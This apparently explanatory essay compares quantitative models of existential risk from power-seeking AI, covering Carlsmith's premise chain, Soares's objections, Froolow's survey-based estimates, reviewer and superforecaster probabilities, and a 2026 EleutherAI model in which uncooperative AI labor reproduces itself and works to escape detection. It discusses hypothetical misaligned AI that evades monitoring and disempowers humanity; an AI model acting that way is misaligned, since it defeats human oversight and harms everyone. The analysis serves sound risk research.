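An author can model catastrophe as the result of several things all going wrong, or survival as the result of several things all going right. With three independent conditions, each 50 percent likely, the chance of catastrophe is 12.5 percent in the first model and 87.5 percent in the second.

| Structure | Calculation | Chance of catastrophe |
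|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe requires three failures | 0.5³ | 12.5% |
| Survival requires three successes | 1 − 0.5³ | 87.5% |

Carlsmith tried to guard against the effects of wording by restating his premises so that readers estimated the chance of each thing going well. Soares objected that this left the structure unchanged. In the restated model, humanity still survives if any one of these things goes well, so a reader who gives each of six premises a 50 percent chance gets a 98 percent chance of survival.

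As a fairer test, Soares suggested listing the things that must all go right for humanity to survive. Humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and is good at it. Multiplying illustrative probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent for these conditions gives a 22.5 percent chance of survival. *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (Soares, 2022) gives a much longer list. For example, researchers must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, the leading developer must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones, and its staff must not leak the technology.

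Such a list is weak because humanity might survive without meeting every condition on it. Carlsmith pointed out that people could still survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and that a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem. Suppose humanity has a 30 percent chance of surviving when at least one of the three conditions fails. The total chance of survival is then 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.3 ≈ 46 percent, about twice the original 22.5 percent.

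Soares partly concedes this. He writes that some of his conditions can substitute for others, so a very good technical solution might make up for poor coordination between countries. He also accepts that the conditions are correlated. The chance of survival can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence, however many problems he lists. A commenter, titotal, noticed that the list also relies on an unstated premise that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity.

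Carlsmith's conditions come closer to being necessary for human disempowerment than Soares's do to being necessary for survival. Power-seeking AI can hardly disempower humanity if nobody can build AI that plans and understands power, but humanity could plausibly survive with only 15 years to prepare. This favors Carlsmith's structure over Soares's, though it doesn't show that Carlsmith's probabilities are high enough.

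Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later worked on *AI 2027*, raised a different worry in his review of Carlsmith's report. He thinks Carlsmith's premises lead readers to ask whether a particular AI system will disempower humanity, when they should also ask whether the world will reach a state in which no developer deploys such a system. If ten developers each have an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. A reader who pictures one typical developer might give a much lower estimate.

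Lifland compares this to a board game in which players aim for a position from which they can expect to win. For AI, one such position might be an agreement among the main developers to slow down, with safer AI systems helping to catch anyone who broke it. Carlsmith agreed that the report could say more about the need for such a position. But he thought estimating the chance of a good future in general would bring in too many other issues, including misuse, disappointing futures and dangers unrelated to AI.

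*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, puts the burden of proof on optimists but gives four ways for humanity to survive, any one of which is enough: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, governments ban the research, the AI's goals keep it from destroying humanity, or people can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Catastrophe requires all four to fail. If each has a 10 percent chance of working, given that the earlier ones failed, the chance of catastrophe is 0.9⁴, or 66 percent. At 50 percent each it is 6 percent, and at 90 percent each it is 0.01 percent.

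The pessimist in this example thinks each failure is nine times as likely as the optimist does, so their totals differ by a factor of 9⁴, or 6,561. The totals also depend on whether the list is complete. Cappelen and colleagues note that one could add "other survival stories". A fifth story with a 50 percent chance would halve the 6 percent to 3 percent.

### Routes to catastrophe that the model leaves out

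A chain of premises usually describes one route to catastrophe. If there are five independent routes and each has a 5 percent chance, a model of one route would give 5 percent, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent.

The five-stage estimate by Bentham's Bulldog, 2.6 percent, covers misaligned AI, and he separately gave misuse an 8 percent chance. If the two are independent, the total is 1 − 0.974 × 0.92, or 10 percent, about four times the five-stage estimate. Harms adds other routes that the five-stage model handles poorly. AI systems might gradually outcompete people, or one rogue system might hold humanity hostage with a weapon even if most other systems are aligned.

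Carlsmith would add only a percentage point or two for routes outside his premises. He points out that nearly every story of a power-seeking catastrophe includes strong incentives to build the AI and a hard alignment problem. One exception he mentions is a world in which alignment is easy but people fail anyway.

Adding routes can also make an estimate too high. Twenty independent routes at 5 percent each give a total of 64 percent, and an author who wants a high total can keep dividing one danger into several. In the five-route example, the total is 25 percent if no two routes can occur together, but 5 percent if they all describe the same event. An author therefore has to say how much a new route overlaps with the others before adding it to the model.

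### When alignment can arrive before catastrophe

Froolow, who has taught modeling in health economics, tested another structural assumption in an essay for an Open Philanthropy contest. He argued that AI forecasters had put far more work into parameters than into structure. To show why structure matters, he changed a model close to Carlsmith's so that events could happen in different orders.

In Carlsmith's chain, the alignment problem is either hard or not. Froolow's model instead depends on which of three events happens first: an AI escapes human control and causes a catastrophe, someone solves alignment, or an unrelated catastrophe such as a pandemic occurs. The first event prevents the other two. Froolow drew dates from his own 2022 survey of people interested in AI risk, ran the simulation thousands of times, and counted how often each event came first. He kept the probabilities of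 the individual steps fixed at their averages so that only the timing varied. The estimated risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe fell from 9.8 to 6.7 percent.

The median respondent expected alignment in 2060 and a catastrophe, if there was one, between 2054 and 2057. In a model that uses only those medians, alignment always arrives a few years too late. But about 20 percent of respondents expected alignment first, and a model that varies the dates includes those cases.

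As an invented example, suppose the catastrophe is equally likely to come in 2045, 2055 or 2065, and alignment in 2050, 2060 or 2070. If the dates are independent, alignment comes first in three of the nine combinations, which would cut a catastrophe risk of 9.8 percent by a third, to 6.5 percent. But if fast AI progress makes both come earlier, the dates pair up as 2045 and 2050, 2055 and 2060, and 2065 and 2070. Alignment then never comes first, and the risk stays at 9.8 percent.

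Froolow also assumes that researchers solve alignment in a single step and that the solution removes the risk completely. He admits this is probably unrealistic. If a solution in the example removed only half the risk, perhaps because some developers ignored it, independent dates would bring the total down to 8.2 percent instead of 6.5 percent.

A more serious problem is that the original 9.8 percent may already account for the chance that alignment is solved in time. People may give a low probability of catastrophe because they expect researchers to solve alignment. If so, a model that adds the chance of solving it in time counts that chance twice. Froolow tries to avoid this by separating worlds in which alignment is trivially easy from those in which it takes work, but survey respondents may not have made that distinction.

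Part of the drop comes from other disasters happening first. If a nuclear war destroys civilization, AI can no longer do so, but this part of the drop doesn't mean that anyone is safer. The experiment shows that the order of events can matter as much as a large change in a parameter. The size of this effect, and perhaps whether it exists in this case, depends on what the respondents had in mind.

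### What a one-way chain leaves out

In Carlsmith's model, serious damage comes before permanent disempowerment. Between the two, governments might ban dangerous research or developers might repair their systems, and either response would change the incentives and technical problems in his earlier premises. His premises form a one-way chain, so he could include these responses only by lowering the probability of disempowerment.

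Carlsmith and Soares disagree about what a warning would do. Soares points to Covid-19, which he describes as a $10 trillion warning about pandemics that didn't get governments to stop risky virus research. Carlsmith thinks an AI attack that killed 50 million people would lead to research bans and even threats to bomb computing centers. Soares accepts that an attack like that might have this effect but doubts there will be such a warning, because an AI able to do that much damage could probably finish the job.

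Suppose developers release five generations of AI, each with a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. If a frightening but survivable accident in the first generation leads to better safeguards that halve the risk from each later generation, the total is 1 − 0.9 × 0.95⁴, or 27 percent. If developers instead repair the visible fault, grow overconfident and release riskier systems, raising each later risk to 15 percent, the total is 53 percent. An author could represent either response in a chain by changing the numbers, but the chain would not show why they changed.

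Models of misuse have the same gap when attackers and defenders adapt to each other. One alternative is a *dynamical model*, which uses equations to describe how quantities change together over time.

### A model with feedback

In 2026, the research group EleutherAI published a dynamical model of whether people can keep control of AI as AI takes over the work of building its successors. David Johnston, its main author, divides this work into two kinds. *Cooperative* labor helps people oversee and correct future systems, and *uncooperative* labor makes that harder. Each tends to produce more of its own kind. The main equations are:

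```
q_u'  = γ × (F_u / F − q_u)
F_u   = (1 − O_fix) × (k_cu × q_c + k_hu × q_h + k_uu × q_u)
O_fix = s / (b + s + e)
```

| Symbol | Meaning | Central starting value |
|---|---|---|
| q_u, q_c | Uncooperative and cooperative shares of AI labor | 5%, 95% |
| q_h | Human labor relative to AI labor | 5 |
| k_cu, k_hu | "Leakage", the rate at which cooperative AI and humans produce uncooperative AI by accident | 0.062 each |
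| k_uu | How well uncooperative labor reproduces itself compared with cooperative labor | 1 |
| s, b, e | Known problems that developers have fixed, known problems they have not, and ways for misbehavior to escape detection | O_fix = 28% |
| F_u, F | New uncooperative labor and all new labor | 0.30, 5.9 |
| γ | How quickly new AI replaces old AI | 1.75 |

In the first equation, uncooperative AI's share moves toward its share of new production. The second adds up the sources of uncooperative AI and removes the fraction that developers catch and fix. The prime in q_u' denotes change as AI labor grows rather than change over calendar time, so fast and slow AI progress follow the same path at different speeds.

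At the start, uncooperative AI makes up 0.30 ÷ 5.9, or about 5 percent, of new production. This matches its current share of the workforce, so that share changes little. As AI labor grows, human labor matters less and uncooperative AI's own reproduction matters more. With no human labor and everything else the same, uncooperative AI would make up about 8 percent of new production. That would increase its share of the workforce, which would further increase its share of new production.

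If developers kept fixing 28 percent of the problem, the uncooperative share of AI would settle at about 16 percent. But the model has three further equations for detection, in which cooperative AI and humans find problems, growth in AI creates new places where problems can go unnoticed, and uncooperative AI works on avoiding detection. As uncooperative AI spreads, the fraction developers fix falls to about 19 percent, and the uncooperative share settles at about 25 percent.

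Small changes to the model can change its outcome. If uncooperative AI reproduces 5 percent better than cooperative AI, its share no longer settles near 25 percent but climbs toward 100 percent. Johnston finds that any one of these changes would keep the share below 10 percent, his threshold for high risk: halving the leakage from AI, making uncooperative AI reproduce at 70 percent of the normal rate, tripling the effort on monitoring, or fixing known problems six times as fast. Changing only today's uncooperative share has no lasting effect, because the model returns to the same long-run path.

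These percentages describe a share of AI labor, so they cannot replace Carlsmith's probability of catastrophe. When Johnston varied the uncertain inputs, 35 percent of the simulated worlds stayed below his high-risk threshold, but crossing that threshold does not mean a takeover occurs.

The model can also predict what people would observe along the way. The chance of staying below the line rises from 35 to 60 percent if observed misbehavior is no higher than today when AI labor catches up with human labor, and falls to 29 percent if it is higher. A good record would not prove safety, because for every simulated path that ends well, another with almost the same observed misbehavior ends badly. A chain of premises offers no comparable sign unless someone adds one.

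However, the model leaves out the kind of feedback that Carlsmith and Soares discuss. Johnston holds policy fixed, so governments and companies never respond to alarming results by spending more on safety. He also keeps leakage constant, which makes failure look gradual. When he represents *AI 2027* with a sudden jump in leakage, control collapses abruptly.

The data are also weak. Johnston treats all observed misbehavior as self-reproducing, although he thinks most of it is not yet. If only a tenth of it is, the uncooperative share settles at about 1.5 percent instead of 25 percent. He assumed equal reproduction rates because he had little evidence for anything else, and these rates are among the parameters that can push the model to a different outcome.

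### How much detail is worth adding?

Extra detail helps when it captures something that affects the answer and there is evidence to set the new parameters. Johnston considers dividing both kinds of AI labor into five groups each, by how well the labor reproduces itself, so that the most persistent kinds of misbehavior could become dominant in the model. But if labor in any of the ten groups could produce labor in any other, the model would need 100 rates, and he already has trouble estimating a single reproduction rate. He notes that epidemiologists have improved their models by dividing an infection into stages. They could check those models against real outbreaks, but AI modelers have no record of takeovers to check theirs against.

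Simple models hide some uncertainties, but they can be more robust. Froolow thinks his version suits questions about a deadline such as 2070, yet he lists several ways Carlsmith's is safer. For instance, progress on alignment might depend more on money or expertise than on time. Carlsmith's broad premise allows for that, while Froolow's race model could give a precise answer based on the wrong cause.

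A consistent bias also compounds with each added step. If an author sets every probability 10 percent too low in relative terms, a three-step model gives 73 percent of the correct final probability, a six-step model 53 percent, and a twelve-step model 28 percent.

With so little data, a sensible approach is to start with the fewest steps that keep the main uncertainties separate, then add one mechanism at a time using the same inputs. Froolow's comparison of 9.8 and 6.7 percent is useful, even though his assumptions are doubtful, because readers can see which change moved the result and decide whether they believe it. If he had published only the more detailed model, they could not have told how much of the lower estimate came from its structure.

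## How does the treatment of uncertainty change the result?

Froolow's comparison kept the probability of each step fixed and changed the structure. His earlier essay, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, kept a structure close to Carlsmith's and let the probabilities vary. He got an 18.7 percent chance of catastrophe when he multiplied the average answers from a survey, but 1.6 percent when he allowed for uncertainty in the same answers.

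The uncertainty here is second-order, meaning uncertainty about what probability to assign. Suppose one coin is fair, and another is drawn at random from a bag in which half the coins land heads 10 percent of the time and the other half 90 percent. Either coin has a 50 percent chance of heads on the first toss. After one head, the chance of another is still 50 percent for the fair coin but 82 percent for the coin from the bag, which is now probably one of the 90 percent coins. Second-order uncertainty therefore affects how far new evidence should move an estimate. It doesn't change the odds on a single toss, so it is surprising that it could cut an estimate of AI risk by a factor of more than ten.

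### How 18.7 percent became 1.6 percent

Froolow wrote the essay for a contest held by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that estimated a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if someone builds AGI. He starts from the premise that a catastrophe requires every one of several steps. He searched two online forums for models with explicit steps and probabilities, and found only Carlsmith's model and ten reviews that put different numbers into it. To fit the contest question, he assumed that AGI exists and added a step to exclude deliberate misuse. He then surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert.

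| Step, given the steps above it | Average answer |
|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
| Aligned AGI is much harder to build than misaligned AGI that looks attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AGI meets inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% |
| It permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 57.0% |
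| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
| Product | 18.7% |

The next premise is that nobody knows these probabilities well. For some steps, the answers differed by a factor of ten or more, and Froolow treated that spread as the community's uncertainty. He then argued that high and low values do not cancel out when multiplied, because a single low value is enough to make the product low. If four steps each have a probability of 60 percent and a fifth has 10 percent, the product is 1.3 percent, and even a sixth step at 100 percent cannot raise it.

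To see how often this happens, Froolow borrowed a method from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018). A computer picks one respondent's answer to each of the six questions at random, usually from a different person each time, and multiplies the answers. He repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3 percent, and about one in twenty were 50 percent or higher.

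Froolow summarized the 5,000 totals with the *geometric mean of odds*. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. To average *n* probabilities this way, one multiplies their odds, takes the *n*th root and converts the result back to a probability. For 1 percent and 49 percent, this gives 9 percent, whereas the ordinary average is 25 percent. For the 5,000 totals, it gave 1.6 percent. He concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3 percent.

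The pattern held in several of his checks. When he used only the experts' answers, or adjusted numbers from Carlsmith and his reviewers, 35 to 40 percent of the totals were still below 3 percent. But the headline figure depended heavily on a few people's answers, and it rose to about 7 percent when he removed outliers, including the lowest tenth of answers to each question.

The essay won a third prize in a later contest, but Schukraft (2023) cautions in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

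### Why the mean stays put

Froolow's own results show that the overall probability of catastrophe must be higher than 1.6 percent. If there is a 5 percent chance of living in a world where the risk is at least 50 percent, those worlds alone contribute at least 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5 percent.

The ordinary average of Froolow's 5,000 totals was 9.65 percent. When he instead took the ordinary average of the answers to each of the six questions and multiplied these averages, he got 9.74 percent. The small gap probably comes from missing answers. Random sampling therefore had little effect on the mean, and the fall from 18.7 to 1.6 percent came from how the averages were taken. The 18.7 percent is a product of geometric means of odds, one for each step, which were higher than the ordinary averages because many answers were close to 100 percent. The 1.6 percent is the geometric mean of odds for the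 totals, most of which were low.

The MTAIR team, whose interactive model also uses Carlsmith's premises, explained why the mean does not move. Let *x* and *y* be the uncertain probabilities of two steps, and let E[ ] stand for the mean. The covariance of *x* and *y* measures whether they tend to be high or low together:

```
cov(x, y) = E[ (x − E[x]) × (y − E[y]) ]
          = E[xy] − E[x]E[y]

so  E[xy] = E[x]E[y] + cov(x, y)
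```

If the two estimates are independent, their covariance is zero, so the mean of their product equals the product of their means. This is true however uncertain each estimate is, and it also applies to six steps.

For example, suppose the probability of each of two steps is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. In the third column of the table, catastrophe requires both steps. In the last column, the same numbers are the chances that each of two safeguards works, and catastrophe follows if either fails.

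| First probability | Second probability | Catastrophe requires both steps | Catastrophe unless both safeguards work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| **Mean** | | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| **Median** | | 0.09 | 0.91 |

Entering 0.5 for each probability gives 0.25 and 0.75, the same as the means. The medians make the risk look lower in one model and higher in the other, though the uncertainty is the same in both. The MTAIR team calls this an illusory paradox, because being less sure of one's beliefs does not make a catastrophe more or less likely.

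The team demonstrated the effect by replacing each of Carlsmith's six probabilities with a distribution and gradually widening the distributions. With no second-order uncertainty, the model gave his original 5 percent. At the widest setting charted, the median fell to about 0.75 percent, while the mean barely changed.

The mean fell slightly because the team held each input's median fixed rather than its mean. This would matter more with wider distributions. In the extreme case, each of the six inputs would be close to 0 or close to 1 with equal chances, so each would average 0.5 and the mean of the product would be 0.5⁶, or 1.6 percent, which matches Froolow's headline figure only by coincidence. Anyone who adds uncertainty to another author's point estimates should say whether those estimates are means or medians.

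### Does the median always fall?

The MTAIR team also states, incorrectly, that the median of a product falls as uncertainty grows, whatever the shape of the distributions. Suppose each factor is *lognormal*, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The logarithm of the product is the sum of the factors' logarithms, so it follows a bell curve too, centered on the sum of their centers. The median of the product is then the product of the medians, however wide the curves are, so two factors with medians of 0.1 always give a median of 0.01. Widening the curves does raise the mean.

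Uncertainty can raise the mean far above the median even when values cannot exceed 1, as is true of probabilities but not of lognormal variables. Suppose each of two steps is equally likely to have a probability of 0.01, 0.1 or 1, independently of the other. The nine possible products have a mean of about 0.14 but a median of only 0.01, which is also the product if both probabilities are known to be 0.1.

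Uncertainty about the steps can raise the median of their product even when each step's mean stays the same. If the probability of each of two steps has a five-in-six chance of being 0.6 and a one-in-six chance of being 0, its mean is 0.5. The product is 0.36 more than two-thirds of the time, so its median is 0.36, compared with 0.25 if both probabilities were known to be 0.5.

The median fell in the team's demonstration because several of Carlsmith's probabilities are high. An estimate of 95 percent can fall by as much as 95 points but rise by only 5. In a model whose steps all have small probabilities, moderate uncertainty around fixed medians would change the median much less.

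### When the estimates move together

The covariance can be positive when two steps depend on the same unknown fact. In the example with 0.1 and 0.9, suppose this dependence makes both probabilities 0.1 or both 0.9. The product is then 0.01 or 0.81, with a mean of 0.41. Both probabilities are 0.4 above their mean of 0.5 or both are 0.4 below it, so the covariance is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the formula also gives 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. Likewise, the chance of two heads is 41 percent when one coin from the bag is tossed twice, but 25 percent when two coins are drawn separately and tossed once each.

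For the two safeguards, the same correlation lowers the mean chance of catastrophe from 0.75 to 0.59, because both are more likely to work at the same time. Correlation between estimates can therefore change the mean, which second-order uncertainty alone cannot do.

Froolow's method mixed survey answers from different people, which removed any tendency for someone who was optimistic about one step to be optimistic about the others. When he instead multiplied each respondent's own six answers, the mean nearly doubled, from 9.65 percent to about 17.3 percent. The geometric mean of odds rose only from 1.6 to 2.3 percent.

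Mixing experts' estimates step by step can greatly change the result. Suppose, as an extreme case, that one expert assigns 10 percent to each of six steps and another assigns 99 percent to each. Multiplying each expert's own estimates gives totals of one in a million and 94 percent, which average 47 percent. If each step's estimate is instead drawn at random from either expert, the mean total is 0.545⁶, or 2.6 percent, and most of the combinations describe a view that neither expert holds.

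Froolow calls the method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters", but he thought the correlations in his data were too weak to overturn his conclusion about low-risk worlds. He may be right, but they are strong enough to matter for the mean. Whether to keep the correlations depends on what causes them. Mixing different people's answers loses information if each person answers consistently because one fact about AI bears on several steps, but it may remove a bias if some respondents are just optimistic and others pessimistic. We can't tell from the survey which explanation is right.

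### Which summary answers which question?

The mean is the right summary for estimating the probability of a catastrophe, setting a fair bet or calculating an expected loss. A commenter on Froolow's essay illustrated this with a bet that is equally likely to have a 1 percent or a 49 percent chance of winning. It pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss. At the mean of 25 percent, the bet gains $5 on average. The geometric mean of odds gives a 9 percent chance, which implies an average loss of about $11, so a bettor using that figure would turn down a good bet.

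Froolow replied that the ordinary average is clearly right for coins, but that survey answers may be more like forecasts, which researchers often pool with the geometric mean of odds. He cared more about the distribution than about either average. The median is useful for showing where the middle estimate lies, but it doesn't show how high the estimates above it are.

The answer to some questions depends on the low end of the distribution. Sandberg and colleagues asked why we see no alien civilizations when common estimates imply that there should be many. In their simplest example, the chance that a star has a civilization is the product of nine factors, each somewhere between 0 and 0.2. Setting every factor to 0.1 gives a chance of one in a billion per star, or an average of 100 civilizations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, and the chance of an empty galaxy is practically zero. When they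 drew the factors at random from that range, the mean was still 100, but the galaxy was empty 21 percent of the time because low draws made civilizations very rare. In Carlsmith's model, by contrast, each draw is already a probability of catastrophe, so the overall probability is the mean of the draws.

A low median risk can still matter to a decision if people can find out whether the actual risk is high or low before they act. Froolow compares this to buying a house in an area where a bad electrician wired some of the houses. Suppose he wired 18 percent of them, and those houses have a 50 percent chance of a fire in the coming year, while the others have a 1 percent chance. The mean risk is about 10 percent and the median is 1 percent. If a fire costs $200,000, and $30,000 of rewiring would reduce a bad house's risk to 1 percent, an owner who can't tell the houses apart should not rewire,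 and expects to lose about $19,600. An owner who can have the wiring inspected would rewire only a bad house, which lowers the expected cost to about $7,400. The inspection is therefore worth up to about $12,200, which can't be calculated from the mean or the median alone.

Froolow draws a similar lesson for AI. He recommends separate plans for a low-risk and a high-risk world, and more research into which one we live in. But his distribution shows how people's answers differ, which may not be how the risk differs between possible worlds. One respondent might think that survival depends on something like a coin toss in 2040. Another might think alignment is equally likely to be very easy, with a 1 percent risk, or nearly hopeless, with a 99 percent risk. Both would answer 50 percent, but research into which world we live in could help only if the second respondent is right. To use the distribution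 for planning, a modeler would have to ask what unknown facts the risk depends on and how likely each is.

### Belief and plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes going beyond probabilities altogether. Lohn argues that probabilities work well for randomness, such as the roll of a known die, but poorly for ignorance, which he considers the main source of uncertainty about AI catastrophe. In his view, replacing a single number with a distribution helps, but it forces the analyst to choose a shape that the evidence rarely justifies. The MTAIR demonstration supports this last point, because the fall in the median depended on the distribution's shape.

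His alternative comes from evidence theory, which measures support for and against a claim separately. Suppose a die has one side with a star, two blank sides, and three hidden sides. *Belief* is the strength of the evidence for an outcome. Only one side certainly has a star, so the Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. *Plausibility* is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against the outcome. Two sides certainly have no star, so the Plausibility is 4/6. The gap between them, 3/6, is ignorance. Someone who assumed that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones would give a probability of 1/3.

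For AI risk, Lohn suggests that experts state three numbers that add up to 1: their certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), their certainty that it will not (N), and their ignorance (I). Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I. He calculates the probability as C ÷ (C + N).

Lohn applies this to a study in which a skeptical group put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.1 percent and a concerned group at 25 percent. Nobody asked the groups for his three numbers, but he shows that their Beliefs could have been identical. The last row of the table gives a probability calculated another way, by dividing the ignorance equally between the two outcomes.

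| | Skeptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty of catastrophe (Belief) | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | 0.4995 | 0.0015 |
| Ignorance | 0.5 | 0.998 |
| Plausibility | 0.5005 | 0.9985 |
| Probability, as C ÷ (C + N) | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| Probability, with ignorance divided equally | 0.25 | 0.50 |

With these numbers, the groups would agree about the evidence for extinction but disagree about the evidence against it. A researcher could focus on that disagreement, but could not identify it from the two probabilities alone.

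The table also shows why triplets are harder to compare. The groups' probabilities differ by a factor of 250 under Lohn's formula but only by a factor of two if the ignorance is divided equally. Comparing a triplet with Carlsmith's 5 percent requires converting it to a single probability, and the choice of conversion can affect the result more than the evidence does.

Converting an existing probability into a triplet is no easier. If an expert says 20 percent, the remaining 80 percent could represent confidence that no catastrophe will happen, which gives a Plausibility of 0.2, or ignorance, which gives a Plausibility of 1. An analyst who considers the expert only 30 percent reliable might multiply both the 20 and the 80 percent by 0.3, treating the 80 percent as confidence, to get a Belief of 0.06 and a Plausibility of 0.76. Combining experts' estimates requires another choice, because the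 available rules can give different answers, as Lohn acknowledges.

The ranges also become very wide in a model with several steps. Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility are not always lower and upper bounds on a probability. But if an analyst treats them as bounds, and each of six independent steps has a Belief of 0.4 and a Plausibility of 0.8, the probability that all six occur lies between about 0.4 percent (0.4⁶) and 26 percent (0.8⁶). For a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, the expected damage would range from about $41 billion to $2.6 trillion. This range may accurately reflect what the experts know, but an official setting a budget would still need a rule for choosing a number within it.

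Lohn concedes that experts have had more practice at estimating probabilities and may be less accurate with the new measures. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and against it. Those answers would help explain why two estimates differ, as long as experts still publish their probabilities instead of leaving readers to derive them from the triplets.

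## What happens when experts with opposing views use the same model?

When two experts put numbers into the same model, they estimate the same outcome through the same steps, so any difference between their totals should come from their beliefs about the world. This holds only if both experts interpret each question the same way and the model can represent their beliefs. In some of these comparisons the experts entered their own numbers, while in others someone else chose the numbers based on the experts' writing.

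### Twelve reviews of Carlsmith's report

Open Philanthropy asked outside readers to review Carlsmith's report and give their own probabilities for his six premises. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains twelve of the reviews, including two added in 2022 and 2023. The numbers are several years old, and some reviewers have probably changed their minds. All figures in the table are percentages.

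| Reviewer | APS systems feasible by 2070 | Strong incentives | Alignment much harder | Great damage | Disempowerment | Existential catastrophe | Reviewer's own total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Ben Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
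| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Neel Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Nate Soares | 85 | – | – | – | – | – | over 77 |
| Christian Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |
| David Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Anonymous computer scientist | over 99 | 50 | – | over 80 | far below 1 | far below 0.1 | under 0.001 |
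| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |

The highest total is nearly four million times the lowest. Much of that range comes from Thorstad, a philosopher who doubted that AI systems would seek power by default and that they could disempower humanity permanently. The panel is so small that one person can change which premise looks the most disputed. Without the anonymous computer scientist, who may have misread the last premise, the alignment premise varies most (0.1 to 80 percent), followed by disempowerment (0.5 to 95 percent). Without Thorstad as well, the widest ranges are for great damage (10 to 95 percent) and feasibility (10 to 90 percent).

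The table also shows that experts with similar totals can disagree about the individual steps. Wallace and the anonymous software engineer both gave about 2 percent. Wallace thought that APS systems would probably not be feasible by 2070, but that misaligned ones would almost certainly do great damage if people deployed them. The engineer expected the systems to be feasible by then but thought early warnings would prevent most of the damage. If both learned that APS systems were feasible and kept their other numbers, Wallace's estimate would rise to about 17 percent and the engineer's to only about 2.5 percent.

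MTAIR's interactive model gives a reviewer median of 9.15 percent. This is probably the product of the median answers to the six premises, since the medians in the table multiply to 8.9 percent. The median of the reviewers' own totals is only about 2.75 percent. The product is higher because many reviewers strongly doubted one premise, but not the same one. Wallace doubted feasibility, Garfinkel doubted that alignment would be much harder, and the engineer doubted that there would be great damage. Taking the median for each premise removes all of these doubts.

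Soares declined to use the six premises because he objected to the format. He gave 85 percent for feasibility, then replaced the remaining premises with two broader steps of his own. He gave 95 percent to each, which brought his overall estimate to 77 percent. The first was similar to Carlsmith's premise on alignment, and the second was that existential catastrophe would follow if the earlier steps held. Wallace gave no answer for the last premise, and the anonymous computer scientist gave none for alignment. The computer scientist had doubts about the definition of APS systems and thought the framing neglected the connection between misaligned AI and human misuse. An academic economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public.

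Reviewers who answered every question may still have interpreted the questions differently. The questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, warned them that some claims were "imprecisely operationalized". Participants in the MTAIR workshop later found an example in the alignment premise. They took it to mean that at least one APS system would be misaligned, which leaves open whether aligned systems would also exist. A reader who imagines many aligned systems helping to defend humanity will give a lower probability of great damage than a reader who imagines none, even if they agree about how dangerous a misaligned system is. The participants suggested splitting the premise into two questions: how hard it is to build aligned systems, and how likely people are to build misaligned ones.

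### Superforecasters on the same premises

The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked a group of superforecasters to assess the premises. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) describes the procedure and results. The superforecasters first answered alone, then could challenge one another on a shared platform, and last updated their forecasts in May 2023. The table gives the median of their final answers.

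| Premise | Carlsmith | Running product | Superforecasters | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems feasible by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Alignment much harder | 40% | 20.8% | 58% | 41.8% |
| Great damage | 65% | 13.5% | 25% | 10.4% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

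Carlsmith's estimates imply a 13.5 percent chance that misaligned systems do a trillion dollars of damage, close to the 10.4 percent implied by the superforecasters' medians. The superforecasters were more pessimistic about alignment but thought misaligned systems were less likely to do that much damage. Almost all of the difference between the final estimates comes from what each expected to follow the damage. Carlsmith gave a 38 percent chance that it would lead to existential catastrophe, while the superforecasters' medians imply 2 percent.

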